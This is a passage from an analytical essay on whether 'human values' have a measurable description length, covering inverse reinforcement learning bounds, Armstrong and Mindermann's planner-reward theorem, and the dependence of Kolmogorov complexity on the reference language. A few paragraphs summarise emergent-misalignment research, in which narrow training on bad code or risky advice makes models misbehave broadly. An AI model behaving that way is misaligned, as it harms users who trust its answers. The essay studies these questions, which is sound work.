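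The numbers come from a theorem by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng about learning from demonstrations. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of a situation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's behaviour will come within ε of the demonstrator's if the number of demonstrations is at least

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ),

where γ determines how far ahead rewards count. Zarncke sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. If rewards count for about 100 steps, a thousand features give roughly 21 billion demonstrations, and ten features give about 120 million. If they count for only about ten steps, both numbers are a hundred times smaller.

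The theorem gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, but a learner might manage with far fewer, so it can't show that complex values would *need* 20 billion. It also takes the features as given. If one of the ten features were the amount of suffering in a situation, defining it might take a billion bits, but k would still be ten.

The comments under Zarncke's post debate a similar point. One commenter supports Zarncke with research on emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing bad code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers often find that one or a few directions in the model's internal activity control this behavior. The commenter infers that the model's whole understanding of morality takes up very little space. The reply that mentioned elephants objects that such a direction works only because the model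 already has a concept of goodness.

The first commenter largely accepts this and answers with an upper limit. The model's concept of goodness presumably lies in the weights that link the direction to everything else, and these can't take up more space than the whole model. A model with 8 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 8 gigabytes, so "some decent approximation of goodness" fits into that space. This is the larger number from the example of the 100 trained numbers, and it is a sound upper limit if the model's approximation really is decent. People were already arguing in 2010 about how good an approximation has to be. The commenter would like to know what fraction of the weights deals with goodness, since this would give the length of the concept itself, but nobody in the discussion has a way to measure it.

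Another commenter questions the bottleneck. Even if the reward circuits in the brain stem are fairly simple, the values a person learns from them may not be, because those values also depend on a lifetime of particular experiences. The commenter doubts that human values are especially simple and says only that they don't fill all the brain's spare capacity.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three quantities as one. The number of dimensions is how many independent numbers it takes to locate something in a space the decoder already has. The number of samples is how many examples a particular learner needs, which depends on its prior assumptions and how much information each example provides. Description length is the number of bits a stated decoder needs to reconstruct something.

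In one of Morris and colleagues' experiments, training adjusted 13 numbers, so the change had 13 dimensions. The model went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of 90,000 attempts marked right or wrong. The resulting change took 208 bits to write down. Someone who knew only the 208-bit figure would badly underestimate how much feedback the training used.

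A single dimension can also take many bits. In a model whose layers pass along 4,096 numbers at a time, writing out one direction takes 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Similarly, a "rank-1" adapter changes a weight matrix along only one direction, but it consists of two long lists of numbers, with thousands of parameters in total. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a study of whether emergent misalignment is robust, uses a single adapter of this kind in one of its two set-ups to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice.

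### Two experiments on the dimensions of preference

Zarncke cites two experiments as evidence that human preferences have few dimensions. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, compares a Llama model of 1 billion parameters with a version tuned to follow instructions, using 80 pairs of answers in which humans had judged one answer better. Chaudhury runs both models on the same text, copies the internal activity of one layer from the tuned model into the original, and measures how much more strongly the original then favours the better answer. A regression to find which layers predict the improvement selects only layer 8 of 16. In another test, on layer 9, copying just the four largest components of the activity has about the same effect as copying all of it (161.6 against 160.3, on the paper's scale).

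How surprising this is depends on how much of the activity's variance those four components contain, and Chaudhury gives two incompatible figures. The passage Zarncke quotes gives about 15%, but the results table gives 0.986. If the four components contain nearly 99% of the variance, it's no surprise that they reproduce nearly all of the effect. The experiment also doesn't give a short description of what tuning did, because the copied activity is the tuned model's response to each text. Reproducing the effect on a new text would require running the tuned model again.

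The other experiment does produce something that works on new text. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, start with 550,000 pairs of answers, in which either a person or a GPT model has labelled the preferred answer. A language model turns each answer into a list of 2,048 or 4,096 numbers, depending on the model, and the researchers subtract the rejected answer's list from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which these differences vary most. Each direction can serve as a reward function that scores answers by how far they lie along it.

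The first direction alone performed about as well overall as a conventionally trained reward function, and most of the directions that did well on some test were among the first 40. To adapt to a particular taste, such as humour or scientific rigour, Luo and colleagues took the first 100 directions and weighted each by how well it fitted five examples of that taste. With the smaller model, this raised accuracy from 71.4% to 90.0%. Using more than 100 directions brought no further improvement.

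This is good evidence that a model with suitable features can learn a lot from a few examples, but weaker evidence that preferences themselves have few dimensions. A hundred random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 84.8% with the smaller model, so much of the improvement didn't depend on finding the main directions of human preference. Luo and colleagues did not check whether the last of the 2,048 or 4,096 directions contain noise or "meaningful subtleties". A subtlety that matters once in ten thousand conversations would hardly show up in these tests, but it could still matter for a very capable AI.

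Zarncke suggests a test of the low-dimensional view: if values have around ten dimensions, improvement in predicting people's choices should level off after about 150 comparisons. On one of Luo and colleagues' benchmarks, it levelled off after only about 15. But 550,000 comparisons had already been used to find the dimensions, so those 15 cover only what was left to learn.

In the same experiment, the number of bits needed depends heavily on what the decoder already has. For the larger model, which has about 8 billion parameters, the weights on 100 directions take 1,600 bits at 16 bits each. If the decoder lacks the directions, they take another 6.6 million bits. If it also lacks the model, that takes a further 64 billion bits, at 8 bits per parameter. The count can also be much smaller, because a fixed formula calculates the 100 weights from the five examples. A decoder that already had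 the formula and the five pairs of answers would need only five bits, one per pair to indicate which answer was better.

Those five bits pick out a single taste, and tastes can conflict. With the smaller model, the weights for scientific rigour and storytelling were negatively correlated (−0.35). A pointer to human values as a whole would also have to specify how much each taste counts, and for whom.

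## The case that there is no single object to measure

A description length belongs to a particular object, as a file size belongs to a particular file. Both views above rest on the assumption that "human values" refers to one such object. On a third view, the term refers to several objects with different description lengths, and we can't determine which one to measure by observing people.

Researchers use the word "values" loosely. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, observes that the literature treats values, goals and preferences as interchangeable targets. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human values define no unique, static target, and cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguishes instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. It also treats three problems as separate: deciding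 what the target should be, finding out what people want, and keeping up when the target changes.

### Four candidates

One candidate is a person's policy, the full rule for how they act in each situation. It includes every typing error they would make and every joke they would laugh at. The upper limit set by the size of the brain applies to this candidate.

The object measured could be a person's policy, meaning what they do in each situation, or the reward function behind it, which is usually much shorter. Describing a weak chess player's policy requires listing blunders in thousands of positions, while "win the game" takes a few lines of code. The reward function can also be longer than the policy. A prisoner who can only eat or refuse one daily meal has a policy of a few bits but may want very complicated things.

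A third candidate is whatever the person would endorse on reflection. Its description could be shorter than that of their present wants, if they conclude that only suffering matters, or longer, if they notice distinctions they had missed. If "reflection" named a definite procedure, a program could run it on a simulated person, and the description would be at most as long as those of the person, the procedure and any information the person receives along the way combined. But philosophers dispute what the procedure is. Survey researchers have found that the order of questions changes what people say about their own values, so reflecting on the same questions in a different order might lead a person to endorse different values.

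The last candidate combines the values of many people. Suppose 1,000 people each rank three options. If all six possible rankings are equally likely, listing everyone's ranking takes about 2,585 bits, while naming the winning option takes about 1.6. Someone also has to choose the rule that produces the winner, and some rules can fail to produce one. If a third of the people rank the options A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, so majority voting between pairs of options produces no winner. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* notes that standard methods of merging preferences into a reward function can violate basic consistency axioms.

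Of these four, an observer could in principle read only the policy off from behaviour. The other three depend on using behaviour to infer what people want, and a theorem limits how far that inference can go. The four are therefore not all definite objects that someone who wanted a bit count could name and measure.

### Splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer someone's reward function from their behaviour. Most methods assume the person acts optimally, or optimally with random slips. Real people make systematic mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017; published at NeurIPS 2018), asked whether an observer could infer a person's mistakes and preferences together.

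One model divides a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's biases, habits and lapses. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Alignment researcher Rohin Shah described the same model on the podcast AXRP (2020), where he agreed with the host that "planning module" belongs in scare quotes.

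Armstrong and Mindermann then consider the easiest possible case for the observer, who already knows the person's policy in every situation and how the world responds to each action. Watching the person further would teach this observer nothing.

Some ambiguity remains even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, doubling all the rewards doesn't change which action is best. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts how many reward values are left undetermined by a policy that gives each action a probability. With |S| states and |A| actions, a reward function has |S| × |A| values, but the policy fixes only |S| × (|A| − 1). Armstrong and Mindermann regard this older kind of ambiguity as either harmless or removable by observing the person in enough different environments. They study a kind that remains even with more environments.

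### An example with two states and two actions

Each night, Sam can go to bed or stay up. Some nights are work nights, with a job in the morning, and the others are free nights. Sam's choice doesn't affect which kind of night comes next. Sam always stays up, which is one of four possible policies, so reporting it takes two bits.

A friend would probably say that Sam wants to sleep on work nights but has fallen into the habit of treating every night as a free night. That account is the top row of the table, but the other rows fit Sam's behaviour equally well. The last column shows what a fully rational assistant would do for Sam if it maximised each row's reward.

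| Planner | Reward on free nights (up, bed) | Reward on work nights (up, bed) | The assistant's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit: do every night what scores highest on a free night | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Up on free nights, bed on work nights |
| Indifferent: stay up whatever the reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
| Greedy: take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Up every night |
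| Anti-greedy: take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Bed every night |
| Reversed habit: do every night what scores lowest on a free night | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Bed on free nights, up on work nights |

All five rows predict that Sam stays up every night. The four rows other than the indifferent one each lead the assistant to a different plan, and together they cover all four possible plans.

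This is an instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, that every reward function is compatible with every policy under some planner. They call the proof trivial, since one can choose a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the policy. They add a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about the loss that can result from not knowing the reward function. Whatever an AI does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. In Sam's case, an assistant that tosses a coin every night can incur exactly half of that largest loss, and one that follows any fixed plan can incur all of it.

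### Why simplicity doesn't choose between the pairs

Results of this kind are common in learning theory, and giving the learner a preference for simple explanations usually removes them. Armstrong and Mindermann's main finding is that such a preference does not remove this one. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, and their argument has three steps.

Any program that outputs a compatible planner and reward can be made to output the policy by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most a small constant longer than the shortest program for a compatible pair.

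Now go the other way, from the policy to the three degenerate pairs, which are the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy rows of the table. The indifferent planner needs only an instruction to ignore its input and run the policy, and its reward is zero everywhere. For the greedy pair, the reward function runs the policy and returns 1 if the action matches and 0 if it doesn't, while the planner loops over the actions and keeps the best. The anti-greedy pair adds two minus signs. Each costs at most a constant more than the policy, so each is within a constant of the shortest pair there is. If a real person's policy took a billion bits and this wrapping took a few hundred, the wrapping would hardly register. (Sam's policy is only two bits long, so there the wrapping would be most of the program.)

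For any planner p, there is a planner −p that does with R what p would do with −R. Applying −p to −R gives the same policy as applying p to R, because the two reversals cancel. Converting one pair into the other takes a fixed, short instruction, so (p, R) and (−p, −R) have nearly the same complexity. The top and bottom rows of the table are such a pair. So for any account of a person's wants, including the right one, an account with exactly opposite wants fits the same behavior and is about as short.

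Armstrong and Mindermann prove these steps for any programming language in which the conversions are short, which they call "c-reasonable", and sketch an extension to measures that penalise running time. They also consider some repairs. Penalising only long reward functions favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, while penalising only long planners favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be of similar length excludes both pairs, but a mixture that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest could still meet that requirement.

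In a note introducing Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an earlier version of the argument, Shah points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It doesn't clearly carry over to the various complexity penalties that machine learning engineers use, though Shah takes the proof as a sign that those would fall short too.

### The conjecture about the reasonable pair

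Nothing so far implies that the reasonable pair, the one that matches human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, is longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, but they call their arguments mostly qualitative.

The first argument is that a reasonable pair contains a great deal of detail about bias. In one experiment on what psychologists call anchoring, people who had just thought about the last digits of their social security numbers offered more for goods when those digits were high. A full description of someone's planner would have to include how strong this effect is in that person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. One can also use a reasonable pair to calculate how much worse the person does in every situation than they could have done. This calculation is trivial for the degenerate pairs, because the loss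 is always zero for the indifferent and greedy planners and always the same for the anti-greedy one.

They also argue that much of this detail is not in the policy, because observers who agree about what someone does can disagree about whether it was a mistake. American and Indian observers have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles on which common choices violate a standard axiom of rationality, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some switched sides after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and haven't found one.

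### The comparison with physics

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, replied that the same argument would imply that a preference for simple theories can't find the laws of physics, which few people conclude. Physicists also split what they observe into two parts, the laws of nature L and the initial conditions C, which together produce the sequence of all events E. This split has degenerate versions too. The initial conditions could be empty and the law "E happens", or the initial conditions could be E itself and the laws do nothing. Both are within a constant of the shortest split. A physicist who accepted the version with empty initial conditions would get absurd answers to "what if" questions. For example, they would have to say that nothing would have changed if someone had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet, since under that law E happens regardless.

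Kokotajlo then proposed that the intended pair might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, which is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove. If so, the shortest program for the policy contains p and R, and each degenerate pair consists of that program plus some extra code. The intended pair would then be only slightly shorter, but that is enough for a simplicity prior to favour it, because each extra bit halves the probability. If two superfluous minus signs add 20 bits, the reversed pair is about a million times less probable than the original.

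The hypothesis also weakens the case for the conjecture. The intended pair can be enormously complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, if the policy is enormously complex too. The pair contains information that the policy lacks, but so does every other specific way of producing the policy.

Armstrong conceded that the theorem has much stronger formal support than the conjecture. He wasn't worried about the three degenerate pairs themselves, because two bits of information would exclude them. But other pairs, almost as degenerate, would still fit, and excluding those would take more information. Armstrong said that anyone who excluded them all would have defined the right pair by hand in the process.

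One commenter on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* described picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, and argued that this choice is a reason to discard every account on which people do the opposite of what they want. Armstrong replied that excluding any specific reward function takes at most one bit, but that very many of the rest are simpler than the right one. The commenter seems right that one assumption can exclude a huge class at once. An assumption that leaves a share q of the prior probability supplies log₂(1/q) bits, however many reward functions it removes. But this doesn't give the number of bits needed to get down to a reward function that would be safe to maximise, and neither Armstrong nor the commenter had an estimate.

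Armstrong rejected the analogy with physics as well. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, he invents a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No evidence could favour one theory over the other, but an engineer can use either. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but an AI that maximised one would produce a very different world from an AI that maximised the other. Kokotajlo's point about launch codes partly answers this objection, because physicists do want a split that answers "what if" questions. Armstrong replied that a full policy already covers what the person would do in situations that never arise, so splitting it is a further step with no counterpart in physics.

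The pair (p, R) determines the policy π, so K(p, R) equals, up to a constant, K(π) plus the extra bits that a decoder holding the shortest program for π would need to find the pair. Armstrong and Kokotajlo's remaining disagreement is about how many extra bits that takes. Armstrong expects many, because someone has to supply the facts about what counts as a bias, and he took the lack of any simple method for deriving those facts from behaviour as evidence. On Kokotajlo's hypothesis, the number is close to zero. Nobody has measured it, so the conjecture is still open.

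Kokotajlo didn't believe the hypothesis. He expected that a better theory of the brain would explain behaviour in terms of many components, and that people would then have to argue about which components an AI should serve and which it should correct. Another participant in the discussion would have been "astonished" if people had a reward function in their heads that drives what they do. If they don't, the shortest program for their behaviour doesn't contain a reward function R.

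### Is the split a fact about the person?

Armstrong thinks the number of bits needed to specify human values is not well defined. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he writes that "agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation we choose for some purpose. He compares it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, but the purpose of Armstrong's stance is to find out what to give people. People find this stance natural because they evolved to understand one another by empathy, and they mostly take the same stance towards each other. Armstrong says an AI without this evolved empathy could predict everyone perfectly, conclude that humans are fully rational, and not be wrong.

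A commenter called Veedrac found this hard to accept. Veedrac prefers a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and thinks that anyone who denies it is mistaken about the world. Veedrac argued that preferences are like temperatures, which we can represent by numbers that rise as things get hotter or by numbers that fall. Neither scale is much simpler, but some things are still objectively hotter than others. Likewise, people can have preferences even if many functions represent them equally well. Armstrong replied that people have preferences in a subjective sense, which was enough for him, but that a generic outside observer would not attribute any specific set to them.

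The theorem doesn't decide this dispute, because it is about policies, and a person's brain contains more than their policy. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice holds a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his manner that he has them. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could read the procedure in her head, though, and found that it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, we would say that she wanted the money.

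This gives Veedrac's side something definite to look for. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, it works only if we can tell which parts of a brain represent cards, chances and money. We would also need a rule for which internal states count as wants, as opposed to urges, fears or habits. A craving for cigarettes is as real a brain state as the wish to quit, and the rule has to determine whether R includes the craving, the wish or both.

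### What the extra assumptions cost

Observation alone can't supply the needed beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They think people share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's mistakes.

Armstrong counts the bits for a small example in *toy model of preference bias and extra information*. Someone is bidding for chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid one's true valuation. An announcer first mentions either 60 or 0 at random, then describes the chocolate as "sweet" if it is milk and "sour" if it is dark. The person bids €50 for milk and €40 for dark after hearing 60, and €30 and €20 after hearing 0. They might value milk at €40 and dark at €30, with anchoring bias moving each bid by €10. They might instead have no bias and enjoy naming numbers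 close to the last one they heard. Or they might prefer dark chocolate, but raise their bid at the pleasant word "sweet" and lower it at "sour", which could also be either a bias or a real pleasure. Armstrong lists six planner-reward pairs that produce these bids. If all six are equally likely, picking one takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, in addition to complete knowledge of the bids.

Another experiment could test this by letting the bidder choose which number the announcer mentions. Someone who enjoys naming nearby numbers would choose 0, to pay less, and someone who knows they are prone to anchoring would choose their own valuation. Armstrong answers that adding another odd pleasure to the reward can always rescue the account without bias. This looks contrived only to someone who already assumes that people want money and don't have such pleasures. He also claims that full rationality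 will always be the simpler explanation, but the theorem shows only that its complexity is within a constant of the simplest explanation's.

The assumptions might take few bits to state. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong suggests that an AI that understands human concepts might need little more than an instruction to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. This instruction is a pointer, like Demski's, and it is short because psychologists have already decided what counts as a mistake.

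Stronger assumptions about how people choose do make rewards recoverable. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), the observer watches someone who is still learning what to do. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average loss shrinks towards zero, the learner's behaviour reveals the best action in each state but nothing general about how the other actions compare. A stronger assumption, known as Boltzmann rationality, is that the probability of picking an action rises with its value in a fixed way. Under this assumption, the inferred rewards can differ from the true ones only by a limited amount. The paper acknowledges that real people don't fit the assumption, because they would have to know the value of every action exactly. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) likewise finds that methods using behaviour alone inevitably rely on strong assumptions about how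 rewards lead to behaviour.

The choice of assumptions can change the bit count by any amount. Take one person whose policy takes a billion bits to specify. With the greedy planner, their reward function also takes about a billion bits, because it contains the whole policy. The indifferent planner is compatible with every reward function, so theirs could be zero everywhere, which takes only a few bits. It could also be one that takes a trillion bits, and there is no upper limit. Two people could therefore agree about everything humans do and count correctly, yet get different lengths for human values because they disagree about which of our actions are mistakes.

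## How far the count depends on the reference language

Two people who agree exactly on what human values are can still disagree about how many bits are needed to specify them, because they may measure program length in different programming languages. A theorem from the 1960s limits the disagreement, but for a single object the limit can be as large as the count itself. The choice of language can therefore matter a lot, although writers often cite the theorem to show that it hardly does.

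### The invariance theorem

*Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) treats a programming language as any computable rule A that takes a program, written as a string of zeros and ones, and either produces an output or never finishes. K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program in A that outputs x.

A language U is universal if it can imitate every other language. This means that for each language A there is a fixed string t, the translator, such that running tp (t followed by p) in U gives the same result as running p in A, for every program p. In practice, t is an interpreter for A written in U. Universal languages exist because one can number all the languages and let U read its input as e zeros, a one, and then a program for language number e. The translator for language number e is then e + 1 bits long.

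The proof of the theorem takes a few lines. Let p be the shortest program for x in A, so its length is K_A(x). Then tp is a program for x in U, and the shortest program for x in U can't be longer than this one. Therefore

K_U(x) ≤ K_A(x) + |t|,

where |t| is the length of the translator. The translator depends on the two languages but not on x. If A is universal too, the same argument works in the other direction, so the two counts never differ by more than the length of the longer translator. Ray Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each found this result independently. It also holds for conditional description length.

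If two languages each have a 5,000-bit interpreter for the other, their counts for any object differ by at most 5,000 bits. This difference becomes negligible as the counts grow. A record of a million tosses of a coin weighted 90 to 10 has a complexity of about 469,000 bits, so 5,000 bits is an uncertainty of about 1%. For a billion tosses, the uncertainty is about 0.001%.

Human values are a single object, which doesn't grow longer while the translator's length stays fixed. The invariance theorem is almost uninformative here, because any two finite numbers differ by some constant. It becomes informative only when someone names the two languages and shows that the translators between them are short. Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT²C²*, call the choice of machine a fundamental problem for short sequences. "Short" here means short compared with the translator, so even a gigabyte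 is short if the translator is a gigabyte long.

### A language in which human values take one bit

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, shows how far apart two universal languages can be, using a record of a million coin tosses. The same construction works with human values. Let v be a complete specification of them, and suppose that its shortest program in some ordinary language U takes a million bits. Now define a rigged language B with two rules:

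- The input 0 outputs v.
- The input 1p does whatever U does with p.

B is universal, since it can run any program of U with one extra bit added. In B, specifying human values takes one bit, and specifying anything else takes exactly one bit more than in U.

The two counts for v differ by about a million bits, which is consistent with the invariance theorem. A translator that lets B run U's programs is one bit long, but a translator t that lets U run B's programs has to contain v, because K_U(v) ≤ |t| + K_B(v). Since K_U(v) is a million and K_B(v) is 1, t must have at least 999,999 bits.

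A learner whose prior matches U gives human values a prior probability of 2^−1,000,000, and a learner whose prior matches B gives them one half. Anyone who argues that a few thousand labels can't carry enough information is assuming a prior much closer to U than to B.

The reference language can also change which of two targets takes more bits. Suppose the goal of maximising the amount of diamond in the universe takes 1,000 bits to specify in U, far fewer than human values. In B, that goal takes 1,001 bits and human values take one. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, point out that one can build a universal machine that reverses the order of any two strings. The order is guaranteed to be the same in both languages only if the gap between the two counts is larger than the combined length of the two translators. So the claim that human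 values are more complex than most goals an AI might have also depends on the language, even though it contains no number.

Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their result depends on the reference language. In a language that encodes the intended planner and reward function as "0" and gives every other pair an enormously long program, choosing the simplest pair would immediately give the intended one.

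### Kolmogorov's expectation

People would choose B only if they already had v and wanted to make it look simple. Kolmogorov thought this kind of objection could be set aside. In his 1965 paper, which Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, he doubts that anyone can single out one universal language "without explicit arbitrariness". But he supposes that the complexities given by different reasonable languages "will converge on hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". On that assumption, he considers the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* almost uniquely defined.

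If Kolmogorov is right, the choice of language barely affects the claim that human values take many bits. A difference of 500 bits would change a count of a million by 0.05%, and would be negligible next to Dearnaley's lowest estimate of 800 million bits. The choice matters much more for small counts. If someone claims that human values take 300 bits, with no decoder except a bare programming language, that figure could reflect the language rather than human values.

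Kolmogorov's supposition that reasonable languages differ by only a few hundred bits depends on which languages count as reasonable. It is plausible for minimal languages, which have a handful of basic operations and therefore short interpreters. Languages that people use are much bigger. The standard Python interpreter has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, although the shortest possible one would surely be far smaller. Programmers also rely on libraries, which can contain anything. If one language comes with a dictionary and a medical textbook and another doesn't, the translator between them may have to include both books. The language with the books would still seem reasonable, but it would probably shorten a description of human values by much more than a few hundred bits.

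### The search for a natural machine

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, consider machines like B a "philosophical nuisance" that arises only in examples designed to produce it. They suggest measuring the length of programs in a processor's native assembly language. A programmer then can't shorten a program by inventing a language in which a short keyword stands for a long string, because the compiled program contains the whole string. They recognise, however, that a manufacturer could still build the string into the processor.

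They therefore assume that the reference machine is "natural", meaning that it doesn't make intuitively complex strings look simple. This is little help with human values, because their complexity is what is in dispute. A more formal version counts a machine as natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that no such agreement exists, that choosing the most natural machine as that reference would be circular, and that this is one of the field's outstanding problems. They still think the choice makes little practical difference as long as the machine is intuitively natural.

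The languages U and B show why the formal test can't settle the matter. If U is the agreed reference, B fails because an interpreter for B in U takes about a million bits. If B is the reference, both pass, B trivially and U because an interpreter for U in B takes one bit. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) consider requiring short interpreters in both directions. U and B would then exclude each other, and someone would still have to say which was the reference. Leike and Hutter observe that the test only moves the choice to the reference machine.

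Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference by using the asymmetry between such machines. B imitates U easily, but U imitates B only with great difficulty, so perhaps unnatural machines are generally the ones that are hard to imitate. To formalize this, Müller imagines feeding random bits to a universal computer. Once B reads a 1, it treats all further input exactly as U would, so it effectively becomes U. Random bits therefore produce a random walk among universal computers. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each computer, those shares could serve as weights. Averaging complexity over all computers with these weights would give a measure that depended on no particular machine, and B would get very little weight.

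No such stable shares exist. Müller constructs an endless series of universal computers in which the walk moves from the first to the second with probability 1/2, from the second to the third with probability 3/4, from the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. The product of all these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk that reaches the first computer has at least a 28% chance of moving along the series forever and never coming back.

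The method works for some restricted sets of computers, but then someone has to choose the set. Müller shows that no set is uniquely natural. We can take any set for which the method works and apply the same computable reshuffling to every computer's outputs, so that each string swaps places with another. The method works equally well for the new set but can give a string a different complexity. Müller interprets the reshuffling as a renaming of what the strings describe. For example, a physicist recording the state of a gas can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and no property of the gas makes either order more natural.

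Describing human values also requires choosing a format, such as a list of situations with the best action in each, or a list of actions with the situations that call for them. A short program can convert between these two formats, so the choice changes the count very little. But a reshuffling that swaps v with the string "0" is also computable. Objecting that this reshuffling is absurdly complicated already requires a language in which to measure complexity. Müller concludes that every attempt to get rid of the constant must fail. The proofs cover only Müller's own method, but it is hard to see how another method could avoid the problem of renaming.

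Delahaye and Zenil tested by experiment whether two kinds of machine give similar results. They ran all 4,096 Turing machines (simple abstract computers) with two states and two symbols, and all 256 elementary cellular automata, in which each cell in a row changes according to its own state and its neighbours'. They counted how often each kind of machine produced each three-bit string, on the principle that simple strings should come up more often. When they grouped each string with its mirror image and its inverse, the order of the groups by frequency was the same for both kinds of machine.

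This is some evidence that simple machines which nobody designed to favour a particular string tend to agree. But there are only three groups of three-bit strings, so chance alone would produce the same order one time in six. Agreement on three-bit strings also may not hold for an object that might take a million bits to specify.

### A weaker requirement on the language

Armstrong and Mindermann require only a language that makes certain conversions between planner-reward pairs easy, such as reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward, or switching to the greedy pair for the same behaviour. A language is c-reasonable if none of these conversions lengthens the shortest program by more than c bits. How small c must be for the language to count as reasonable is a matter of intuition.

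This definition excludes B, because reversing the signs in B adds about a million bits. The intended pair takes one bit, but the same pair with its signs reversed still takes about a million, since no other program can use the shortcut that the input 0 provides.

A small change to the language can greatly reduce the count while still meeting the definition. Let C be a language like U, except that it stores v in a library that any program can call. A program in C needs only a few bits to fetch v, and a few more to reverse its signs or turn it into the greedy pair. C is c-reasonable for about the same c as U, yet human values take about a million bits in U and only a few in C. The requirement constrains the differences between related pairs, which is all that Armstrong and Mindermann need, but it doesn't fix the total, which the argument about feedback relies on.

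Description lengths in C are conditional description lengths in U, given v. The same is true of a language with any library built in, so people who disagree about whether to count the information in a pretrained model are also disagreeing about the reference language.

### Predictors recover from a bad language, but agents may not

The choice of language matters much less for someone who only wants to predict. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of predicting the next symbol in a sequence, considers every program that fits the symbols so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. If the sequence is binary and some program generates it, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the language changes this complexity by at most the length of a translator, so, as Leike and Hutter note, it changes the number of errors only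 by a constant.

Rathmanner and Hutter add that the choice of universal machine matters only while there is little data. After a short sequence, any continuation is predicted by some universal machine. They suggest putting everything already known, if necessary all of science, in front of the sequence so that it is no longer short. An AI that has read most of what people have written about right and wrong is in roughly this position when it predicts what they will say next. But more data helps only where the remaining hypotheses make different predictions, and the planner and reward theorems describe pairs that give the same predictions about everything a person does.

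Leike and Hutter show that an agent that acts has no such protection. They study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. AIXI assigns a probability to every computable environment, with higher probabilities for those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. It learns from its observations, but its actions determine what it observes.

Leike and Hutter take any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, and construct what they call a dogmatic prior. It gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The rest of the weight goes to the agent's original beliefs. While the agent follows π, this environment and the original beliefs predict the same observations, so the agent never gets evidence that deviating would not end its rewards.

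The agent deviates from π only if obeying looks almost worthless. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the threshold, ε, is 0.01. The threatening environment then has about 99% of the probability. Deviating can bring reward only in the remaining 1% or so, so its expected value is below 0.01 even with the best possible result there. As long as the agent expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing, it does nothing. In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and π predicts every third bit correctly. An agent that is dogmatic about π does worse than one that guesses at random, although an agent that cares only about the next reward would abandon π.

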